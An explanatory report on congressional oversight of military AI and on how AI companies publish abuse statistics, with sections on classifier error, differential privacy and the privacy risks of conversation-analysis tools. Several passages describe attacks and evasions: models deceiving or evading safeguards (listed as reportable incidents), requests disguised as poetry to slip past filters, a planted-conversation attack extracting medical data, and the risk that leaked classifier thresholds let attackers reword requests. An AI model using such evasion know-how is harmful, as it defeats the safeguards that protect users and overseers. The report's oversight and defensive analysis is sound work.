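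Congress could put some of these rules into law, where a defence secretary couldn't change them alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require the following:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
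- The system must keep records of "target selection data and logic".
- The Pentagon must set up an incident repository to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The second provision would help an investigator most. After a strike on the wrong building, a record of the data would show whether the system had an old map, a mistaken identification or a wrong instruction. The "logic" would be harder to record. A simple program follows rules that an engineer can read, but a language model's written explanation of why it chose a target may not describe how it chose. A tamper-evident log of the inputs, model version and output would be more reliable evidence.

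An incident repository could reveal software faults that individual units miss. A unit may put one near miss down to bad luck, but a record of 30 across the armed forces could point to a fault in the software. Units may not want to report their own mistakes, however. A House subcommittee proposed a separate incident and vulnerability reporting programme, listed as section 1501 in the House Armed Services Committee's text. According to Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the proposal included protection for people who make disclosures, but its other details were vague. Without that protection, a repository would probably contain many reports of technical faults and few of bad orders.

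Individual senators proposed more outside reporting. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), introduced by Mark Kelly, would have the Pentagon report to the defence committees twice a year on its autonomous weapons and publish its testing standards, unclassified as far as practicable. The committee's draft included substantial parts of Kelly's bill. A second U.S. Senate bill (2026), from Kirsten Gillibrand, would require vendors to notify the Pentagon of listed incidents, such as a model evading its safeguards, behaving deceptively or acting without authority. It would not require vendors or the Pentagon to report the Pentagon's own misconduct to anyone else.

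The Senate draft is weaker on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. It also gives more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law in early December. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate on the bill failed because it needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. Its announcement does not indicate whether the text kept the targeting records or the incident repository. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported the same week that the two chambers still had differences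 to resolve.

Last year's defence law requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to create a steering committee on the most advanced systems, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. These measures could improve the department's buying decisions, but they don't let anyone outside the department see how it uses the systems it buys.

### Five possible checkers

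Secrecy rules out most of the people who check civilian uses, such as journalists, complainants and ordinary auditors. Five groups could still see at least some of the evidence.

| Checker | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Most of the department's records, including classified ones | Investigate complaints, demand documents, publish findings | The defence secretary can block some sensitive inquiries, though he must give Congress his reasons; the president can dismiss the inspector |
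| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change the law, cut funding | Few technical staff; members often learn only what officials choose to tell them |
| Courts | Evidence in a case, sometimes in closed session | Stop an unlawful use, award compensation | Someone must know of a harm before suing; judges often defer on national security |
| Cleared outside auditors | Whatever their terms of appointment allow | Test systems, sample logs, report to an oversight body | The government grants their clearances and can withdraw them |
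| Vendors | Requests and answers on systems they run | Block requests, report concerns, end the contract | They want the business and seldom know the purpose of a request |

An inspector general is best placed to investigate a single suspicious use of AI. The Pentagon's inspector general has shown that the office can criticise even the defence secretary. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of an air strike over the messaging app Signal. Hegseth declined an interview, and the app had deleted many of the messages, so investigators relied partly on copies that a magazine had published. An inspector investigating a secret use of AI could not expect a journalist to have copies of the evidence. Trump had also dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025, so anyone in the post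 knows that a president can easily remove them.

Congress has the strongest powers, but it is slow. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation programme before the committee published a summary in December 2014, almost six years after the programme ended. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched computers used by the committee's staff. The committee still gave the public a detailed account of a secret programme, which no vendor or internal office had done.

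Committees also depend on others to find problems. GAO recently examined how the Pentagon oversees its own AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that GAO found the responsible office was 70% understaffed, nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and a coordinating council had gone months without meeting. The Pentagon does not seem to have hired the people it needs to check AI use through its chain of command.

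Courts can supervise secret programmes if the law requires officials to report to them. The secret court that approved the NSA's phone-records programme had ordered analysts to search the database only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been comparing new call records each day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The government had described the list inaccurately to the judges for more than two years. The court found out because the Justice Department told it, which shows that it had no independent means of checking.

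Britain has tried something closer to cleared outside auditors. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose inspectors visit the intelligence agencies, read their files and contribute to a public annual report. In 2019 the commissioner called the way MI5, the domestic security service, had handled some intercepted data "undoubtedly unlawful". Inspections had missed the problem, which MI5 disclosed itself years after some of its staff first knew of it. But after the disclosure, the commissioner could demand changes and keep checking whether MI5 had made them.

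An American version would need a firm legal basis, because the Supreme Court has largely left decisions on security clearances to the executive. If the Pentagon could withdraw an auditor's clearance after an unwelcome finding, the auditor would be little more independent than the Pentagon's own staff. A law could instead have Congress or a court appoint the auditors, and require the Pentagon to justify to that body any refusal of access. Qualified AI auditors are already scarce, and probably very few have done classified work.

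### Elected control and outside checks

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. It argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

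The argument against letting vendors veto military uses is strong. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and a soldier may die if air-defence software stops working because a company has changed its filter. The value of a veto also depends on the vendor. People who admire Anthropic's two bans might object to a company that refused to help defend an ally because its owner disliked the ally's government. If the public wants to forbid mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Congress can forbid them for every supplier at once. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, calls on Congress to do much the same.

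The argument shows that a company shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon system on its own authority. It doesn't show that a company must sell on any terms, that the government may punish it across the whole economy for declining, or that the officials who use a system should be the only people who check it. Members of Congress are also elected, and they write the laws that "all lawful purposes" refers to, but they can't correct a secret interpretation of a law if nobody shows it to them. Voters also can't hold a president responsible for a programme they don't know about.

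The history of the phone-records programme supports critics of self-policing. The agency had many lawyers, its own inspector general and a court overseeing it, yet it still broke its rules for years. But the same criticism applies to the vendors. If OpenAI researchers with security clearances find a violation and settle it privately with the Pentagon, the company has also policed itself in secret, and the public is no better informed. OpenAI has a commercial reason to settle quietly, so its oversight should give little reassurance to people who distrust the chain of command.

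The vendor is more useful as a source of evidence than as a judge. It can hold records that commanders don't control, and an inspector general or a committee can compare them with the military's own. If the classifiers on a classified network blocked 40 requests for domestic surveillance in a month, an inspector with access to the vendor's log could read them, find out who made them and ask whether the same people later used another company's model for the surveillance.

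## What do AI companies publish about abuse, and what do the figures mean?

Outsiders can't see an AI company's logs, so they have to judge how well it polices its customers from published totals, such as the number of accounts it banned. No worldwide rule sets what those totals must include, so companies publish different figures, and even figures with the same name can measure different activities.

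### What six companies disclose

Anthropic publishes the most about bans. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It doesn't break the bans down by reason or say how many accounts it had in total. OpenAI mainly publishes information about child-abuse reports and government requests for users' data. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives no totals for bans or appeals, although its *Transparency and content moderation* tells users how to appeal.

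American law requires companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The number of these reports is therefore the easiest abuse figure to find. xAI, for example, told the Senate in a letter that it had sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026 (Fernández, 2026). The letter gives no figures for bans, appeals or data requests.

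Google, Microsoft and Meta have published transparency reports for years, but their AI products are hard to find in them. A European report from Google for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot. Google also doesn't separate AI-related cases from its other child-abuse reports, according to the *WIRED* article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Microsoft's reports have usually grouped its consumer services together. Meta sent NCMEC nearly 11 million reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many involved its AI assistant.

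| Company | Bans and appeals | Reports to NCMEC | Government data requests | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals, 42,000 reversals (January–June 2026) | 15,079 (January–June 2026) | Separate half-yearly reports | Reasons for bans; number of accounts |
| OpenAI | No worldwide totals | 126,597 (January–June 2026) | 620 for account data, 146 for content, 28 emergencies (January–June 2026) | Worldwide bans and appeals |
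| Google | Figures for YouTube and other services | Company-wide total | Company-wide total | A full set of figures for Gemini |
| Microsoft | Figures for consumer services | Company-wide total | Company-wide total | A full set of figures for Copilot |
| Meta | Figures for its social networks | Nearly 11 million (2025) | Company-wide total | A full set of figures for Meta AI |
| xAI | None in its Senate letter | Over 135,000 (2025); over 127,000 (2026, to 22 April) | None in its Senate letter | Bans, appeals and number of users |

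The reports to NCMEC also leave out adult victims. Ossoff (2026), in *Letter to X re Nudify Apps*, cites outside estimates that people used xAI's Grok to post at least 23,000 sexualised images of children and 1.8 million of women on X within days. Even if xAI had reported every image of a child, the images of women would not appear in its total.

A bare count of government requests is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how often the company handed over data. A fuller report from OpenAI for July to December 2025 shows that the company disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details, 62 of 75 requests for content and one of ten emergency requests.

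The EU's Digital Services Act partly standardises the format of these reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both fill in the EU's standard templates, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But companies using the same template may still define its categories differently. OpenAI files warnings under "suspension", and if it removes an item and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. Its list of covered services includes ChatGPT but not the interface that developers use to build on its models.

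### Four different measures

An enforcement count is the number of actions a company took, so its meaning depends on what the company counts as one action. xAI resubmitted improved reports for 28,255 users after NCMEC complained about missing details. If those were all the users behind its 135,000 reports, it had filed almost five reports per user. OpenAI warns that several of its reports can concern the same user or file, and that it also counts follow-up reports. This helps explain why its 126,597 reports in early 2026 covered slightly fewer pieces of content (126,226).

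Prevalence is the estimated share of all use that is abusive, whether or not anyone caught it. Meta has long estimated it for Facebook and Instagram by having reviewers label a sample of the content people viewed. In early 2025, it estimated that violent and graphic material made up about nine in every 10,000 views on Facebook. Because Meta counts views, a violating post that a million people saw adds far more to the estimate than a thousand that nobody opened. A chatbot company would have to choose whether to count conversations, messages or users, and each choice would give a different figure.

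Severity is the amount of harm that the abuse did or could have done. Companies mostly convey it through case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6, and that these were its first reports of what it considers high-impact influence campaigns. On the scale OpenAI has used since 2024, a campaign scores higher as it spreads to new platforms, the mainstream press and prominent people. A count of banned accounts would not show this severity, because the two operations together might add only a few dozen accounts, fewer than a single spammer can open.

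Other companies publish case studies too. Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, with Iranian groups the heaviest users. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service. Case studies help other companies recognise an attacker's methods, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits OpenAI for publishing them regularly. But they are a poor guide to how common abuse is, because companies choose which cases to describe. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024, which excludes any it disrupted without reporting.

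Time to detection is the time between the first abusive use and the company noticing it. It may matter more than the number of bans, since an attacker who keeps access for three months can do much more damage than one who loses it in an hour. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said it detected the group in mid-September and investigated for ten days, but readers also needed the date of the first attack to work out how long the group had gone unnoticed.

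The times in OpenAI's European report show how quickly the company acted after someone complained, which is easy to confuse with this measure. The averages can distort even that, because OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. Suppose 1,000 complaints in one subcategory took an hour each, three in another took 50 hours each and two in a third took 60 hours each. The published median would be 50 hours, although 1,000 of the 1,005 complaints took one hour.

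### Why bans can double

Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 10,000 break its rules, and it catches and bans 40% of those, or 4,000 accounts. Six months later it bans 8,000. Any of at least four changes could explain the increase.

| What changed | Accounts | Accounts breaking the rules | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More abuse | 1 million | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
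| Wider rule | 1 million | 20,000, half of them newly forbidden | 40% | 8,000 |
| More customers | 2 million | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |

The number of abusers who haven't been banned rises from 6,000 to 12,000 if abuse has increased, but falls to 2,000 if detection has improved. A company could therefore issue the same press release about 8,000 bans whether its service had become much more dangerous or much safer.

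Anthropic's bans roughly doubled during 2025. The table below combines the 2026 figures above with the company's earlier disclosures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
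| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

For the first half of 2025, Anthropic mentioned only its Usage Policy as a ground for bans. For the second half, it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude. Some of the doubling in bans may therefore come from counting more kinds of bans, unless Anthropic had been counting them all along.

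That can't explain the nearly eightfold jump in 2026, because the stated grounds stayed the same. Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. Fake accounts are one possibility. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. But the whole increase would require about 500 networks of that size, so rapid growth in customers or a new detection system probably contributed too.

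The reversals are more worrying, because Anthropic overturned about one in ten appealed bans in early 2026, roughly three times the earlier rate. This suggests that its new bans included more mistakes or that its reviewers became more forgiving. Only 0.4% of all bans were mistakes if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, but the share rises to about 10%, or 1.2 million users, if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true share is probably between these figures, since people who run fake accounts seldom appeal, but many honest users don't either. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

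Child-abuse figures have changed for similar reasons. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in early 2025, when it mentioned only software that recognises known images. By the end of the year it had added classifiers, which can also spot new material, and the half-year figure was 5,005. In 2026 it began counting reports instead of pieces of content, so the latest figure, 15,079, isn't comparable with either. It also began splitting the total by detection method, and attributed 2,018 of the reports to classifiers for new images.

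A legal change can have an even larger effect. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and Congress made such reports compulsory in between. NCMEC thinks the new figure gives a more realistic picture of how much trafficking there is, which means the old one was far too low.

### Correcting for classifier error

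A company can't read every conversation, so it might use a classifier to estimate how many are abusive. The classifier misses some abuse and wrongly flags some innocent conversations, so the share it flags is not the prevalence of abuse.

Let p be the true prevalence, s the share of abusive conversations that the classifier catches and w the share of innocent ones that it wrongly flags. The flagged share, f, is then

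f = s × p + w × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − w) / (s − w).

Suppose the classifier flags 0.2% of conversations, catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Then

p = (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0011, or about 0.11%.

In a million conversations, about 1,110 are abusive. The classifier catches 1,000 of them and misses 110. It also flags about 1,000 innocent conversations, so half of its 2,000 flags are false, even though it wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand. A company that published 0.2% as its abuse rate would report nearly twice the true rate. If each flag concerned a different user, a company that banned every flagged user would ban as many innocent people as guilty ones.

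The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.15% of innocent conversations instead of 0.1%, the estimated prevalence falls by half, to 0.06%. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, every flag could be false and there may be no abuse at all. The catch rate matters less here. Lowering it from 90% to 70% raises the estimate only to 0.14%.

Measuring such a small error rate takes a lot of work. If reviewers check 10,000 innocent conversations and find that the classifier flagged ten, their best estimate is 0.1%. But because of chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With those limits, the formula gives a prevalence of abuse as high as 0.17% or as low as 0.02%. If a company publishes a single figure without a range, readers can't see how uncertain it is.

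Abusers also adapt. If they learn to write in ways the classifier misses, the flagged share will fall, and a company that still assumes a 90% catch rate will report that abuse is declining.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published an unusually informative set of rates. It estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These rates measure distress, but the same kind of estimate would work for abuse.

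ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The denominator shows that such conversations are a tiny part of ChatGPT's use, even though they involve as many people as live in a large city. It also helps readers interpret growth. If the number of users and the number in distress both doubled, the unchanged rate would show that users were no more likely to be in distress than before.

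Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, pointed out in the *New York Times* that the company had given no rates for earlier months. Several families had by then blamed ChatGPT for a relative's suicide or breakdown, and OpenAI said it had made its model safer. Without earlier figures, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking. Adler wanted OpenAI to publish such data regularly, as some social media companies do.

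A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people talked about suicide every week, but about 62 million if different people did so each week. The two groups would need different responses, since people in the first might need lasting professional care, while many in the second might be going through a brief crisis.

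The announcement also gave no error rates for the method behind the estimates, though OpenAI did warn that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. A classifier that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 would produce a figure of 0.07% even if nobody was in crisis. Human judgement is also an imperfect check, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in these conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

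### The surge in AI-related reports to NCMEC

NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people took this increase for a surge in AI-made abuse images.

In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and none concerned an image that AI had made. Amazon had found the images while scanning material from the public web before using it to train its models. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to a box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Companies ticked it when a user made an abuse image with AI, but also when a user uploaded an existing abuse photograph to a chatbot or when the company found one in its training data. The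 public learned where Amazon's reports came from only in January 2026, through a Bloomberg investigation. By then, a press release for a Senate bill had cited the surge in reports.

Most of the images weren't abuse material either. Amazon's scan looked for matches with known images and used a deliberately loose threshold to avoid missing any. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 of its training-data reports for 2025, then confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6% as false. This is the classifier problem on a very large scale. Amazon had scanned billions of items, and if the number was five billion, a false-match rate of 0.02% would have produced about a million false reports.

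NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the reports that did not come from Amazon:

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise engaging with an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
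| Abuse material in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

NCMEC's largest figure for people possessing, making or trying to make such material is 182,000, only about an eighth of the headline total. That is still a serious number, and companies' labels understate the problem. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that sent in the files had marked only about 11,000.

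A count of reports is also a poor measure of how useful they were. None of Amazon's 1.1 million gave police anything to act on, and more than 90% of xAI's were unusable at first because they contained too little information about the user. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists xAI among the companies whose reports mostly did not show where the offence had happened. Both companies have since improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them. Its total for 2026 should therefore fall steeply, but neither that fall nor the earlier rise is good evidence of a change in the amount of child abuse.

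### Figures that would allow comparison

Better reporting forms would prevent some of this confusion. NCMEC has told Pfefferkorn that it is working on more detailed reporting as part of a multi-year project. Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* says members of the industry group are developing a standard template for reporting AI-generated abuse material. Neither effort covers fraud, hacking or the other abuse behind most bans. A common set of figures for all these kinds of abuse, published every six months, would need at least the following.

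| Figure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Active accounts | Accounts used at least once in the period, with chat products and developer access shown separately |
| Bans | Accounts closed, by rule broken. Warnings and temporary suspensions go in separate columns, as do accounts that belong to one network |
| Mistaken bans | Appeals and reversals for bans made in that period, plus the error rate in a random sample of bans that nobody appealed |
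| Prevalence | Estimated share of conversations, and of active accounts, that broke the rules, with a range and the classifier's error rates |
| Severity | Confirmed cases at each level of a published scale, including cases without a public case study |
| Time to detection | Median and slowest tenth of cases, from first abusive use to first flag and from flag to action |
| Child-abuse reports | Reports, users and unique files, each counted separately and split into AI-made images, uploads and training data, with later retractions |
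| Government data requests | Requests received, requests that led to disclosure and accounts affected, by country and type |
| Changes in method | Any new rule, detection tool or way of counting, with the date it took effect |

Companies would have to publish some of these figures less precisely than they record them, to protect users and avoid helping abusers. They already hold most of the data, because banning an account or deciding an appeal creates a record. Prevalence would take the most work to measure, because people have to read and label a large sample of conversations, including many that the classifier did not flag.

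When a company changes its rules or detection tools, it should publish one period's figures under both the old and the new method. Anthropic could have done this in 2025 by reporting how many of its 1.45 million bans were based on the Usage Policy alone. Readers could then have compared that number with the earlier figure of 690,000.

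## How can abuse figures be published without helping attackers or exposing users?

A detailed abuse report can identify someone whose account the company banned or whose conversations it analysed. It can also show attackers what the company is able to detect. A method that prevents one of these harms may not prevent the other.

Combining figures across countries can protect users' identities, but it doesn't make it safe to publish gaps in a company's detection software. Suppose a company reports that it banned one account in Iceland for asking how to poison a relative. Attackers learn almost nothing from this, but in a country of about 400,000 people somebody may guess who it was. Counting the case in a European total instead would protect the person. If the company also reports that its software looks for hacking requests only in English, it exposes no users but helps every attacker who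 can write in another language.

### Hiding small numbers

A common way to protect people is small-cell suppression, which leaves out any count below a set minimum. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code uses a version of it for surveillance statistics. The Director of National Intelligence must publish certain estimates as "fewer than 500" when they fall below that number.

Suppressing a small figure can fail if readers can work it out by subtraction. Suppose a company bans 1,240 accounts and publishes the total, along with 900 bans for fraud and 337 for hacking. It hides the only other category, threats of violence, because the number is below ten. But 1,240 − 900 − 337 = 3, so any reader can recover it. The company could also hide the hacking figure, so that readers would learn only that hacking and threats came to 340. Or it could merge the two categories or round the total. All of these lose detail,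 and none works if the company publishes the missing number elsewhere on its website.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a similar example. If 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That is reasonable, because a count of one or three is dangerous only if someone can work out who is in it or learn something new about them.

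Some very small figures are safe to publish. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, based on an analysis of 250,000. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, and nobody could use it to identify the people involved among millions of users. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because with only five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.001% to nearly 0.005%.

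Case studies can expose people more easily than counts can. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, cites a ruling by the EU's highest court about a press release. Because press releases are meant for journalists, the court considered whether an investigative journalist, with better research skills than most people, could identify the person described. AI companies write their reports on hackers and propagandists for much the same readers, so removing a name may not be enough to hide someone's identity.

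### Adding random noise

Differential privacy means adding calibrated random noise so that a published figure reveals almost nothing about any one person. Unlike suppression, it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of data, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. In its simplest form, a method M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E,

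Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E],

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so including a particular account can make any published result at most 1.65 times as likely. A reader who sees the result can't tell with much confidence whether that account was in the data.

For a simple count, a company can draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one account can change the count, divided by ε. If the company counts each account once and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The noise then has an average size of 2 and is no larger than 6 about 95% of the time.

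If the true count were 12,000, the company would nearly always publish a number between 11,994 and 12,006, which is accurate enough for any public purpose. If the true count were 4, the published number would usually fall between −2 and 10, and readers couldn't tell whether the company had banned four people or none. The method is meant to obscure small counts, because readers could learn far more about each person from an accurate count of 4 than from an accurate count of 12,000.

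The guarantee depends on what the company counts. If it counts flagged conversations and one account can contribute up to ten, the noise scale has to rise from 2 to 20 to give each account the same protection. Differential privacy protects individual account holders but does very little to protect the company's detection methods, because noise that hides one account does little to hide a large group. Suppose a criminal knows that a rival ran 500 fake accounts in May and wants to know whether the company caught them. If monthly bans are usually steady, a jump of 500 will be obvious despite noise of about 2.

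Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. If the company published the same count of 4 on 100 different days, with fresh noise each time, the errors would tend to cancel out. Someone who averaged the 100 figures and rounded the result would recover the true count more than 90% of the time. The ε values add up, so 100 releases at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 50, and the limit of e^50 is too large to guarantee anything. A company can avoid this by drawing the noise once and reusing the same noisy figure. It also needs an overall limit on ε for everything it publishes about the same accounts, since tables that sort the same bans by rule, country and product each use up part of it.

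### Summarising conversations without publishing them

Abuse counts reveal little about what abusers were trying to do, and the conversations that would show this are full of private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without people having to read them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any descriptions that still contain them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group that passed all four steps contained private information.

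Clio has two limitations as a source of abuse figures. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding rare misuse, such as one person's serious attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic also removes some privacy protections when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. These investigations have no minimum group sizes or final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

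This arrangement is sensible because a company has to identify specific accounts to ban them. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing keywords for search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke its rules. But the results of such an investigation lack Clio's usual privacy protections, and Anthropic would need to restore them before publishing anything.

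Even Clio's full protections have no mathematical guarantee, because they depend on models reliably leaving out private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these protections on their own copy of Clio. They added conversations to the data that were written to make the system reveal medical details from other, artificial conversations. In the most successful tests, they recovered the medical history of up to 65% of their targets. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack and told the researchers about several defences it was exploring.

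Anthropic has since opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations and received only grouped results. Anthropic then gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. The lab identified nobody, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

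Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial audit does not rule out their attack. Anthropic considers it impractical for an outsider to plant conversations, partly because the outsider would not know a study's research question or when data was being collected. It also thinks a malicious researcher's only real opportunity would be in designing the study. Annamalai and colleagues worry about someone who combines the two roles, using inside knowledge of a study to plant conversations that exploit it. They are right that this person would avoid some of the obstacles Anthropic describes. But the planted conversations would still have to be picked in a random sample and get past human reviewers, so the attack would be much harder on the real system than in the laboratory.

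*Urania*, a system from Google Research (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), offers a formal privacy guarantee instead. It uses differential privacy to group conversations, then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary using only the most common keywords. That second model never receives a conversation, so it can't leak one even if it fails to follow its instructions.

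Urania's summaries lose detail, because a summary built from a fixed list of keywords will probably miss a new kind of fraud that has no keyword yet. Its privacy guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so someone who has discussed the same illness in 50 conversations has much weaker protection. And Urania does nothing to keep attackers from learning about a company's defences, since even a perfectly private summary could still reveal that many users get past the safeguards by disguising their requests as poetry.

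### Protecting detection methods

Attackers can already see which of their own accounts a company has banned. Published figures help them mainly by showing what happens to other people and which kinds of abuse the company doesn't look for. A zero can be especially useful. If a company reports no bans for voice-cloning fraud while its rivals report thousands, a fraudster may conclude that the company doesn't check for it.

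Combining categories hides some of the details that would help attackers. A company could publish one figure for all hacking bans without breaking it down by detection tool. It could also report what abusers attempted but leave out how they got past the safeguards. Anthropic took this approach in its research pilot. It shared most of the groups that described violations, altered or withheld less than 5% of groups in each study, and told the researchers which groups it had altered or withheld and why.

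Delaying publication helps when the information goes out of date. If a company replaced a detector in July, attackers gain little from learning in December what the old one missed in spring. But figures on a weakness the company still hasn't fixed would be just as useful to them in December.

Companies can also withhold the thresholds at which their software acts. Many classifiers score each request and flag it if the score is high enough. An attacker who knew the threshold and could estimate the scores could reword a request until it passed. Overall accuracy is usually safer to publish, and so are some specific weaknesses. In their 2024 paper, Tamkin and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations. But it would be reckless to disclose an unfixed gap in detecting requests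 for biological weapons.

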